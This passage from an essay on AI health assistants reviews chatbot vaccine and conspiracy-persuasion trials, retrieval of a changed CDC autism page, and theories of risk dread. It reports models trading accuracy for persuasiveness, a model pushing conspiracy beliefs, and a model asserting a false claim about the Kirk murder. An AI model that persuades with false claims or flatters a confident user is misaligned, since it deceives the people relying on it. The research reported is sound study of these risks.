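Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but they may differ once people leave. If the parents who most disliked being lobbied closed the chat, those who stayed would be easier to persuade, and the chatbot would look more effective than it was. Parents who left had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general, which hints that this happened.

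Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers from those of similar parents. This works only if the parents who left would have reacted like the similar parents who stayed. Under the harsher assumption that nobody who left had changed their mind, the default chatbot's immediate gain would fall from 12 points to roughly 10, and the leaflet's from 13.5 to about 12. So dropout probably doesn't account for the whole gain over no message. If it distorted the comparison with the leaflet, it most likely made the chatbots look better than they were, unless some of the parents who left were already persuaded.

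A larger American trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, had less of a problem with dropout. In October 2025, researchers assigned 7,368 people to a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo about the HPV vaccine, a CDC brochure, or a conversation about something else. The dropout rate was 12% for the vaccine conversation, 14% for the brochure and 5% for the unrelated conversation. The results held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

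The conversation raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7, compared with 8.0 and 5.5 for the brochure. Neither difference between the conversation and the brochure was statistically significant. Sehgal and colleagues had cited an earlier version of this work as evidence that a chatbot could beat a brochure, so the newer result removes most of the disagreement between the trials. More participants gained over 30 points with the conversation than with the brochure. But some participants had no children yet, and saying they would vaccinate a hypothetical daughter required no commitment.

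### A trial in Chinese schools

One trial did find a change in behaviour. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes, rather than individual parents, in Shanghai and Anhui Province in the first half of 2024. In half the classes, parents could use a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks. It drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked, which included where to get the vaccine and how to book. Coordinators sent these parents the link every four days. The other parents got only the usual local vaccine promotion.

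After two weeks, 7.1% of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 parents in the comparison group. Almost half the chatbot group had asked a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the comparison group.

Most of that 7.1% is appointments that parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group, a gain of about 12 more girls vaccinated per 1,000. Some of the appointments will have led to vaccinations later, since the vaccine parents preferred was in short supply and the wait could be six months or longer.

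The length of the conversations doesn't explain why this trial succeeded. The typical session lasted 2.9 minutes and the typical parent logged in once, about the same exposure as in Sehgal's trial. The comparison group doesn't explain it either, because Sehgal's team also compared vaccinations against a group of parents who got no message.

The parents were also very different. In China, 74% of the chatbot group were willing to vaccinate their daughters before the trial began. The chatbot did not raise that share or increase confidence in the vaccine, but it did improve parents' knowledge, from 6.3 to 7.1 correct answers out of 10. It therefore seems to have prompted willing parents to act, whereas Sehgal's chatbot had to persuade reluctant ones. Practical information about clinics may have helped, and so may the link sent every four days. Hou and colleagues accept that these reminders alone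 could have raised interest. In the Walmart trial, text messages with no chatbot raised flu vaccination by 2 percentage points.

An experiment in Kenya and Nigeria shows that a chatbot can change what people intend to do without using a language model. One of the researchers describes it in the Center for Global Development's *The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?*. The participants were Facebook users who had not had a Covid-19 vaccine. The researchers wrote several replies to each common worry, tested which worked best, and used those in a scripted chatbot. It raised willingness to get vaccinated more than a chatbot that sent everyone the same announcements, and the gain was largest among the most hesitant people. The announcements were probably less persuasive than a full official leaflet would have been.

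| Trial | Chatbot | Compared with | Intention or willingness | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | GPT-4o, one session | No message; official material | Up at first, but no more than with the leaflet | No clear change in 45 days |
| *Personalized AI Dialogues* | GPT-4 Turbo, one session | Unrelated chat; CDC brochure | Up, about as much as with the brochure | Not measured |
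| Hou and colleagues | GPT-4 with a checked database, two weeks | Usual promotion | No change | Up, mostly reported appointments |
| Kenya and Nigeria | Scripted replies | The same announcements for everyone | Up by more than with announcements | Not measured |

The trials that measured intention found gains but did not show that anyone acted on them. One trial did find a change in behaviour, but it found no change in willingness. None of these trials has yet shown that a conversation can both reduce a frightened parent's fear and lead to the child being vaccinated.

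### What makes the conversations persuasive

The idea that a chatbot could shift stubborn beliefs comes largely from experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 then argued against it in conversation with them. Their belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, far more than corrections usually achieve.

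In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the procedure, changing one feature at a time. Participants first explained their theory and the evidence for it. A model turned this explanation into a single statement, and participants rated how sure they were that it was true, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The first experiment used GPT-4 and had 1,290 participants.

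| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The exchange is presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| The model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| The model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The model may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. With these group sizes, the researchers could have missed a moderate loss in any other row, up to about half the standard effect. Still, the result suggests that a health assistant can't substitute warmth for evidence and reasoning. Sehgal's team similarly found, when they looked back at their chat logs, that parents who got more personalised empathy ended up less willing to vaccinate. That comparison wasn't randomised, however, and a chatbot may offer more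 sympathy to a parent who is resisting.

In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, participants' average belief in their theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after a conversation about it, but by only 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. A single message tailored to the person's own reasons had about 79% of the conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 100%). This fits the vaccine trials, where a good leaflet did about as well as a chatbot. Most participants still thought their theory was more likely true than false, though 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side.

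### Conversations about breaking news

A model can draw on a large literature of rebuttals to old conspiracy theories, but not in the first week of a new scare. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of two American shootings: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They used Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5.

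Participants who suspected a conspiracy talked with the model about it, talked with the model about an unrelated topic, or read a list of 15 checked facts. Compared with the unrelated chat, the conversation about the conspiracy lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk murder. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model used fewer facts and focused more on how little anyone knew and which sources were reliable.

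These experiments had the same problem with dropout. In the Trump study, 32 people left the conversation about the shooting, three left the unrelated chat and nobody left the list of facts. The researchers counted everyone who left as unchanged. They also calculated a worst case by removing the most extreme results from the groups that had kept more people. The estimated effects stayed above zero, although some margins of error in the smaller Trump study then included zero.

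It is less clear whether the effect carries over to later events. When police caught another gunman on Trump's property two months after the first shooting, people who had discussed the first attempt with the model had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden. After the Kirk study, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

None of these trials dealt with a reactor accident or a phone mast, so applying their results to radiation is an extrapolation. The two shootings are probably the closest parallel to the first days of a nuclear accident, when people are alarmed and officials know little. In 34 conversations the model produced the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because the event was newer than its training data. A similar mistake about an evacuation order could put someone in danger. The conversations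 also reduced suspicion of a cover-up before investigators had finished their work, an effect that would have been harmful in Kyiv in the first days after Chernobyl.

The conspiracy experiments suggest that conversations persuade by supplying evidence. There is much less evidence about masts than about MMR, so an honest assistant would have less evidence to offer the tenant than the parent.

### Persuasion and accuracy

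In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that more persuasive AI models tended to be less truthful. They had 19 models try to persuade people in Britain on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 participants, and then checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

Telling a model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Another method generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made the models' claims less accurate. A likely reason is that a model told to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones and adds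 false ones, which look much the same to the reader.

Hackenburg's team also found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, a larger advantage than in *Just the Facts* or the vaccine trials. The short message didn't respond to the participant's own reasons, and it had room for far fewer facts. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, close to the share of the HPV leaflet and chatbot effects that remained after 45 days.

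A model can also push people towards a false belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they could weaken it. People rated the misleading model as more informative, so user ratings are a poor check on accuracy. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to strengthen these beliefs by about two-thirds and barely reduced its ability to weaken them. A later correction also reversed the increase in belief.

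So persuasion doesn't have to make a model less accurate. In the GPT-4 Turbo trial, the model was trying to persuade parents, but a second AI model checked its 15,559 claims and judged only 0.4% medically inaccurate. The facts about HPV vaccination supported the trial model's case, and nobody had specially trained it to persuade. The risk of inaccuracy is greater when a company rewards a model for changing minds, or when the evidence is too thin to support a confident case. Both could apply to an assistant built to reassure people about masts.

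### Who asks chatbots about health

Researchers in these trials chose the topic and told the model which way to argue, whereas people outside them bring their own questions. In March 2026, 32% of American adults told KFF, a health research organisation, that they had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Another KFF poll (2026), of 2,480 adults in May, found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Just over half of adults felt confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true.

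In its May poll, KFF (2026) also asked adults about four vaccine myths, including the claim that MMR has been "proven to cause autism in children". For each myth, fewer than one in ten were sure it was true, 31% to 44% called it "definitely false", and at least half answered "probably true" or "probably false". Among adults who used AI for health advice at least weekly (20% of the total), 35% thought the MMR claim was probably or definitely true, compared with 20% of those who never used it for health. The link remained after KFF adjusted for age, race, education and political party.

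The poll questioned people only once, so it can't show whether chatbots spread the myth or people who already believed it were more likely to use chatbots. Parents who already worry about vaccines have more reason to ask about them. Suppose a quarter of adults lean towards the myth, and 28% of them consult a chatbot every week, compared with 17% of everyone else. Then 35% of weekly users would lean towards the myth, as in the poll, even if no chatbot had changed anyone's mind.

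Something else could also cause both the chatbot use and the belief. People who distrust doctors may turn to chatbots and also doubt vaccines. In the same poll, 39% of adults without a health care provider they trusted leaned towards the MMR myth, compared with 24% of those who had one. Social media could have a similar effect. Of the people who used it weekly for health advice, 37% leaned towards the myth, and some of them also use chatbots. KFF's adjustment for factors such as age and education doesn't remove differences in how worried people are or where else they get their information.

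Other evidence makes it unlikely that chatbots routinely teach people this myth. The models that Chen and colleagues tested rejected most vaccine myths, and talking to a chatbot raised intentions to vaccinate in both HPV trials with reluctant parents. However, the chatbots in those trials had instructions to support vaccination, and an ordinary assistant might give a worse answer to a leading question or go along with a user who seems sure. To settle the matter, researchers would have to encourage a randomly chosen group of participants to ask an ordinary assistant their own vaccine questions, and compare their beliefs with those of the other participants a few months later.

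## What should an assistant say when health authorities disagree?

The vaccine trials compared chatbots with official health leaflets and treated the leaflets as correct. AI companies in the United States could once make the same assumption, because an assistant that repeated the CDC on vaccines nearly always agreed with the evidence and with most doctors. Since November 2025, following the official source has not been sufficient. Federal agencies have changed some of their positions with little new evidence, and states, medical associations and a federal judge have opposed them.

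### The CDC's page on autism

The CDC changed its page *Autism and Vaccines* on 19 November 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025). The page sets out the reasons given by HHS, the US health department, which oversees the CDC and is run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. HHS argues that the sentence "vaccines do not cause autism" breaks the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish. It says no study has shown the sentence to be true for the vaccines babies get in their first year. One of these is DTaP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. HHS lists four expert reviews, from 1991 to 2021, that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines of this type.

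That is a fair point about DTaP, but it does not apply to MMR. HHS accepts on the same page that reviewers found no association between MMR and autism and rated the strength of this evidence as high. It then objects that the studies were observational and could have missed effects in a vulnerable minority. It names a Danish study from 2002 but not the larger one from 2019, which found no increased risk among children with an autistic sibling.

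HHS also picks out one result from the supplement to the Danish aluminium study. Among children born from 2007 to 2018, each extra milligram of aluminium was associated with a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome. The main result for neurodevelopmental disorders was in the opposite direction. The study covered 50 conditions, so at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would produce two or three significant results, about half of them in the direction of harm. Splitting the children by year of birth makes chance findings more likely. The Asperger's result may deserve a follow-up, but it is a weak reason to change the advice to parents.

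Eric Fombonne, an autism researcher, told The Transmitter that the page's writers had cherry-picked data to support what they already believed. According to ABC 17 News, Alycia Halladay of the Autism Science Foundation says HHS administrators supplied the text and no CDC scientist vetted it. If so, the usual reason to defer to an agency, that its specialists have checked the claim, doesn't apply to this page. Four days after the change, Larson (2025), a researcher in immunology and vaccines, formally asked the government to correct the page and take it down.

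In September 2026, the CDC's page still had its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. Kennedy had promised Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote he needed to become health secretary, that he would not alter the CDC's wording on autism. IFLScience suggests that the heading survived because of this promise. The CDC revised the page again in July 2026, and Cassidy then agreed to back the government's nominee to lead the agency. But the new version still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based, according to Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*.

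### Competing vaccine schedules

The federal government recommended vaccinating every child against 17 diseases until January 2026, when it cut the list to 11. It said this would bring the United States into line with other rich countries and help restore trust. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the country's main association of children's doctors, published its own schedule that month and kept the longer list. It argued that no new evidence justified the cuts.

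The AAP and other groups had also sued, and in March a federal judge halted the new schedule and blocked Kennedy's appointees from serving on the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. According to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026), the case concerns the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out the steps agencies must follow when they change policy. The ruling therefore does not settle which schedule is better for children.

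On 10 August President Trump responded with an executive order that recommends fewer vaccines for most children and calls on parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. The order does not mention autism, but Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in diagnoses. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research programme has missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism.

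The March ruling may not last. At an appeal hearing on 6 October, a government lawyer argued that it was preventing the advisory committee from meeting at all (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one appeal judge could not tell what legal authority the block on the appointments was based on. In September, a judge in California let a group of states pursue a separate challenge to the cuts (Law360, *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*).

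A parent who asked for "the official schedule" in October 2026 could therefore have been given the president's order, the older federal schedule that applied while the new one was on hold, or a state's advice, and each answer would have been defensible. The Massachusetts governor's office has told residents to rely on state health information instead of federal information. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) describes John Snyder, a Massachusetts pediatrician who used to send worried families to the CDC's website but no longer trusts it. In a January KFF poll, only 44% of adults had at least some confidence in federal agencies' recommendations on childhood vaccine schedules. Distrust was common in both parties, with 51% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans expressing that level of confidence.

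### Phones and nuclear power

Also in January, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took down web pages saying that mobile phones are not dangerous. An HHS spokesman said the pages held "old conclusions" and that the department was starting a new study, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Studying Cellphone Effects On Health* (2026). Kennedy has long suspected that phones cause illnesses including cancer, and some scientists also want more precautions. On 17 September, HHS (2026) asked the public and experts for evidence on the health effects of electromagnetic fields. Etzel (2026), in *RFK Jr. takes step toward renewed electromagnetic radiation rules*, presents the request as a move towards new regulation.

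The government has pushed for more reassurance about nuclear power, but for more alarm about vaccines and phones. In a May 2025 order, the president pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear no-threshold model. The agency's July 2026 proposal kept a linear model despite that pressure, so it would also be a mistake to distrust every federal agency. An assistant that simply followed the government's preferences would have become more alarming about vaccines and phones, and more reassuring about reactors, without much new evidence on any of them.

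### How a changed page becomes an answer

Many assistants search for relevant pages before they answer, a method called retrieval. The program adds text from a few of those pages to what the model reads, and the model writes an answer that fits that text. Search systems and the companies that use them often favour government sites on health questions. A site keeps that advantage after its owner changes what a page says, so the new claim can reach users as soon as the search system updates its copy.

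On autism, retrieval can also give the model a source that contradicts its training. The model learned from thousands of older pages that vaccines do not cause autism, but a current CDC page calls this claim unfounded. If the company has instructed the model to rely on retrieved sources, its answer will probably follow the CDC page. That answer would mislead the parent, and an automatic check that compares answers with their sources would miss the problem because the answer matches its citation.

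Many retrieval systems split pages into short passages and select only the closest matches. One passage might contain little more than the surviving heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", while the next contains the paragraph that disputes it. Two parents could therefore ask nearly the same question and get opposite answers, both citing the CDC.

Deleting a page, by contrast, moves other sources up in search results. If the tenant asks about phones and cancer, a search can no longer return the FDA's old pages, so a page from the World Health Organization or from a shop that sells radiation shields might take their place.

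Blocking the CDC's whole website would be a poor solution. Maureen Durkin, a public health researcher, told The Transmitter that most of its information on autism, apart from the vaccine update, is accurate and helpful. Ross reports that in the University of Pennsylvania test, ChatGPT cited the CDC for the measles vaccine schedule but did not adopt its new position on autism. Either ChatGPT evaluated the CDC's claims one by one, or it answered the autism question from its training. Only evaluating each claim would protect users the next time an agency changes a page on a less well-known topic.

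### The government's own chatbot

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that promises answers "only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the site's developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The site is close to a pure test of what happens when an assistant defers to the national government.

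In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician and journalist Céline Gounder reports asking the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. She says it got some right and some wrong. Its health answers cite agencies that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. runs, including the CDC. A wrong answer about autism might be an accurate summary of a misleading page, in which case a better model would not fix it.

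Test results for such a service can also go out of date quickly. America.gov at first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering some political questions but kept correcting some of his other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that for a time some users got answers about the election while others got refusals. Whoever made the change, it shows that answers can shift within hours while the official sources stay the same. Testers would need to repeat health questions regularly and from several accounts.

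On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" and free them from "medical tyranny". That argument is hard to reconcile with America.gov's design. A second opinion is useful because it can differ from the first, and a chatbot restricted to government sources has little basis for disagreeing with the CDC.

### False claims in clinical language

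A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026 suggests why models may be slow to question an official page. The researchers put false medical claims into different kinds of text, and models accepted them far more often in clinical language, like that of a hospital note, than in casual social media posts.

The models apparently used a text's style as an authority cue, a sign that its writer knows the subject. This shortcut is often reasonable, because doctors' notes are more reliable than strangers' posts, but anyone can imitate the style. A rumour about a phone mast becomes more convincing to a model when someone rewrites it with a dose, a diagnosis and a reference. The CDC's autism page has many such cues, including citations with page numbers, quotations from expert reviews and a percentage from a supplementary figure, as well as its government address.

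Applying the result to that page is an extrapolation, though, because the study tested invented claims, not selective accounts of real research. Companies have also updated many of the models that researchers tested in that period, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In a simple, direct test, researchers could give a model the same false claim in casual and clinical versions, each with and without a government address, and measure how much each cue adds.

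### Four rules for choosing sources

An assistant could defer to the national agency, defer to most expert bodies worldwide, weigh the primary evidence, or present the disagreement. The table shows roughly what an assistant following each rule would have said about the autism page and in two earlier cases where officials gave mistaken reassurance.

| Rule | Autism page, 2026 | British beef, 1990 | Pandemrix and narcolepsy, March 2010 |
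|---|---|---|---|
| National agency | A link has not been ruled out | Beef is safe | The vaccine is safe |
| Majority of expert bodies | There is no link | The risk is remote, if most bodies relied on British data | The vaccine is safe |
| Primary evidence | No link with MMR; fewer studies of DTaP | Probably a small risk, but serious if real and hard to exclude | Nobody has studied this yet |
| Present the disagreement | Authorities differ | Some scientists doubt the official view | No public disagreement to report |

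Deferring to the national agency fails in all three cases, though the rule is predictable and users can check whether the assistant has followed it. National agencies also know things that nobody else does, such as which batch of a vaccine a company has recalled or which roads are open after a nuclear accident. Deferring to them may be the only workable rule in the first hours of an emergency, but it is a much weaker rule for scientific questions that researchers in many countries have studied.

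An assistant that follows the majority of expert bodies will be right about vaccines and autism, and it would have served parents in Japan well during the HPV vaccine scare. But a majority is more reliable than a single agency only to the extent that the agencies reach their views independently. Suppose each of five agencies has an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they work separately, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If all five rely on the same review, the majority will be right 80% of the time, no better than one agency. Health agencies often use the same studies, so the true figure is usually somewhere in between. With Pandemrix, agreement among European authorities was weak evidence of safety because none of them had looked for narcolepsy.

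What most health authorities say is also a poor guide to recommendations, as opposed to facts. HHS defended its shorter schedule by pointing to other rich countries, so an assistant that sided with most countries could end up supporting the cuts that the AAP opposes. Countries have good reasons to recommend different vaccines. For example, hepatitis B is more common in some places, and some health systems are better at finding infected mothers before they give birth. Whether MMR causes autism does not depend on the country. An assistant should treat "Does it cause harm?" and "Should every child have it?" as separate questions, even when a parent asks them together.

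Weighing the primary evidence gives the best answers in the table, but only when the model does it well. The model would find that the CDC's strongest point concerns DTaP and that the page includes substantial concessions about MMR. For beef, it would have found the warning that ministers left out. But this rule is the most vulnerable to false claims in clinical language. A model that reads studies itself can also be misled by a fake paper, as chatbots were with the invented eye disease, or give too much weight to one striking subgroup. Specialists also disagree about evidence, as they did over the rat studies of radiofrequency fields.

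Another objection is that a company whose assistant overrules a health agency makes that choice for millions of people who did not elect it. This objection has some force, but the company also makes a choice when it has the assistant repeat an agency's advice, and when it decides which agency to repeat. It can at least make its choice open to challenge by having the assistant link to the official page and explain why it disagrees.

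Presenting the disagreement works well when the evidence is divided, as with phone use in pregnancy. On vaccines and autism, saying "authorities differ" would be true but misleading, because it gives one disputed web page the same weight as decades of studies. In the experiment by Böhm and colleagues, Americans who read the CDC's new text became less willing to vaccinate, and an even-handed summary of that text might have a similar effect.

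Leaving the disagreement out is risky too. Many parents will have seen or heard about the CDC's page. People on social media both celebrated and criticised its new wording. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) notes that online accounts often treat a change in official guidance as proof that the earlier statements were lies. An assistant that says there is no link without mentioning the CDC could seem to be part of a cover-up. It would do better to mention the page and explain why the evidence does not support it.

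### Asking what changed

None of the four rules is good enough alone. When there is enough evidence, the assistant should put it first and check its own reading against expert bodies in other countries. National and local agencies remain the best source for practical matters such as recalls, school requirements and where to get a vaccine. If the national agency departs from the evidence, the assistant should say so even when the user hasn't asked.

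When an agency changes its position, an assistant can also ask what new evidence prompted the change.

| Official change | New evidence given at the time |
|---|---|
| Beef and the human brain disease, March 1996 | Ten people with a new form of the disease |
| Japan suspends its HPV recommendation, June 2013 | Reports of symptoms, but a review had found no sign that the vaccine caused them |
| British advice on AstraZeneca's vaccine for under-30s, April 2021 | 79 cases of unusual clots after about 20 million doses |
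| CDC page on autism, November 2025 | Mostly reviews from 1991 to 2021, plus one subgroup result |
| FDA removes its phone pages, January 2026 | None; a study was still to come |

An assistant that asked this question would have accepted the British changes on beef and AstraZeneca at once and been suspicious of the other three. It would not have been biased towards reassurance, since both of the changes it accepted were warnings. Nobody has tested whether models can apply the question reliably, and an agency that wanted to mislead could present weak evidence in convincing clinical language.

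The question doesn't help when officials should change their position but haven't. In March 2010 no authority had said anything about Pandemrix and narcolepsy, so an assistant would have found no change to examine or dispute to report, and would have had to notice the gap in the evidence itself.

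## Should an assistant try to talk people out of dread?

An assistant with good evidence could try to reduce the tenant's fear of the phone mast to match the risk, or it could give the facts without trying to change the fear. The choice depends partly on what dread is, which scholars of risk have debated for decades. Correcting dread helps people if it is mostly a mistake about probability. But if dread expresses a view about who may impose a danger on whom, arguing someone out of it is closer to political persuasion.

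### Dread as neglected probability

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes the first view. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he blames much public fear on people's neglect of probability, which grows worse when an outcome stirs strong emotion. His earlier essay on Slovic's work, *The Laws of Fear* (2001), concludes that sensible law "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people".

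Sunstein's clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Participants imagined facing some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid it.

| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid the penalty | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

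If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered about $7. Each participant saw only one probability, though, and a shock has no obvious price. The value of a 1% chance of losing $20 is easy to work out, so part of the difference between the shock and money results may come from easier arithmetic rather than weaker emotion.

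Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk rose from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000, the average offer rose from $71 to $194. Among students who read a gruesome description of the cancer, it rose from $133 to $241. Sunstein stresses that the first increase is 173% and the second only 81%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the increases were similar in dollars ($123 and $108). *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports a stronger result, in which offers to remove a vividly described cancer risk did not change when the probability changed tenfold.

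People overlook differences between small probabilities even when they are calm. In one study that Sunstein cites, participants were willing to pay the same average premium to insure against a 1 in 100,000 risk as against a 1 in 10 million risk. So a parent who doesn't react to "1 in 40,000" may not know how to interpret the number.

The most relevant experiments, by Peter Sandman and colleagues, compared radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon. People felt much more threatened by the waste, even when the risks were identical. The gap was about as large as the effect of making a risk 4,000 times greater. Comparisons with normal risk levels reduced the gap, but only to the effect of making a risk about 2,000 times greater.

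### Dread as an objection to unfair risks

Slovic would interpret the gap between waste and radon differently. He thinks experts mostly count deaths, while the public also considers whether people agreed to a risk, can control it and share it fairly. He writes that each "side must respect the insights and intelligence of the other". The best support for his view comes from the psychometric surveys, in which respondents saw nuclear power as more involuntary and catastrophic than X-rays. Someone can reasonably mind nuclear waste more than radon at the same probability of harm, because radon is natural, whereas a company or a government produces the waste and decides where to put it.

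Concern about catastrophe can also be reasonable. One hazard might kill one person somewhere in the country every year, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people in a single town. Both kill one person a year on average, but only the second could destroy a community, so someone can prefer the first without having made a mistake in arithmetic.

Sunstein agrees in part. He thinks governments should take special care over risks that fall on poor people or are costly to avoid, but he doubts that such values explain most of the disagreement between experts and the public. One of Sandman's results supports him. People reacted to nuclear waste in the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, although someone who cares about fairness should still prefer the unfair risk that kills a tenth as many people.

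A defender of Slovic could answer that some people object to having a risk imposed on them, just as a homeowner can object to a trespasser who does no damage. This is a good defence of a resident who opposes a reactor because the town had no vote, but it doesn't defend a parent who believes that the MMR vaccine often causes autism, because that belief is false.

Sunstein also accepts that focusing on the worst case can be sensible when nobody can assign a probability. Families in Kyiv were in that position in the first days after Chernobyl, and so were the first parents to notice narcolepsy in their children after vaccination with Pandemrix.

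### Dread as part of a worldview

The third account is cultural cognition. In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argue that people's ideas of a good society shape which dangers they believe in. Someone who resents the power of large companies, for example, will more readily believe that a reactor is dangerous than someone who admires industry. Slovic co-wrote the review, so the theory extends the earlier position rather than replacing it.

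Nuclear power fits this account fairly well. In the OECD survey, people on the left tended to rate risks higher, although the sample was not representative. Vaccines currently fit it less well. The CDC's new text on autism had similar effects on Americans across political affiliations, and distrust of federal advice on vaccine schedules is common in both parties.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replies that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, the limits on what people know and how well they reason. People partly get their fears from those around them, and a whole community can be sincerely wrong. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answer that worldviews affect experts' judgements too, and that a real commitment to democracy "forbids simply dismissing" the public's judgements. Sjöberg's argument that experts play down the risks they manage gives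 some support to the claim about experts' worldviews.

Kahan, Braman and their co-authors concede that leaving decisions to expert cost-benefit analysis may protect the law from divisive politics in which groups use regulation to endorse their own vision of society. They want procedures that are rational and also respect different worldviews, but say these would be difficult to design.

These writers were arguing about what governments should do when millions of people are afraid for different reasons. A regulator has to set one exposure limit for all of them. An assistant talks to one person at a time and can ask what worries them, so it doesn't need to decide which theory best describes the public.

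### Facts and values in the same question

People who ask "Is it safe?" are asking both how likely harm is and how much harm is acceptable, and evidence can answer only the first question.

| | Parent who wants to refuse MMR | Resident who opposes a nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly factual | Does the vaccine cause autism? How likely is measles here this year? | How likely is a serious accident? What dose do neighbours get from a working plant? |
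| Mostly about values | How much risk may I accept for my child in order to protect other people's? | Should our town carry a risk for electricity that others use? |
| Both | Can I trust the people who recommend it? | Would a gas plant be better? |

One way to tell whether an objection depends on a factual belief is to ask whether it would survive a change in that belief. If the resident would still object to a plant that was ten times safer, a more accurate accident estimate won't settle the matter. If the parent would vaccinate once convinced that the autism link is false, the parent needs evidence. People don't always give their real reason, though. A resident who dislikes the power company may talk about cancer at a planning hearing because that claim carries more weight there.

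Choosing which facts to give can also involve values. The number of deaths per unit of electricity favours nuclear power, while the number of people who might have to leave their homes counts against it. Both measures are accurate, but an assistant that offered only one would be taking a side.

### Informing, promoting or supporting

An assistant could aim to inform a choice, to promote the choice that health agencies favour, or to support whatever the user has decided. Suppose the parent asks for help with a letter refusing MMR, and the resident asks for help with an objection to the plant.

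| Aim | The parent's letter | The resident's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give the evidence on autism, side effects and measles, and explain the rules on exemptions | Give the evidence on accidents, doses and alternatives, and explain how the hearing works |
| Promote | Argue for vaccination and perhaps decline to write the letter | Argue that the plant is safe enough |
| Support | Write the most convincing letter possible | Write the most convincing objection possible |

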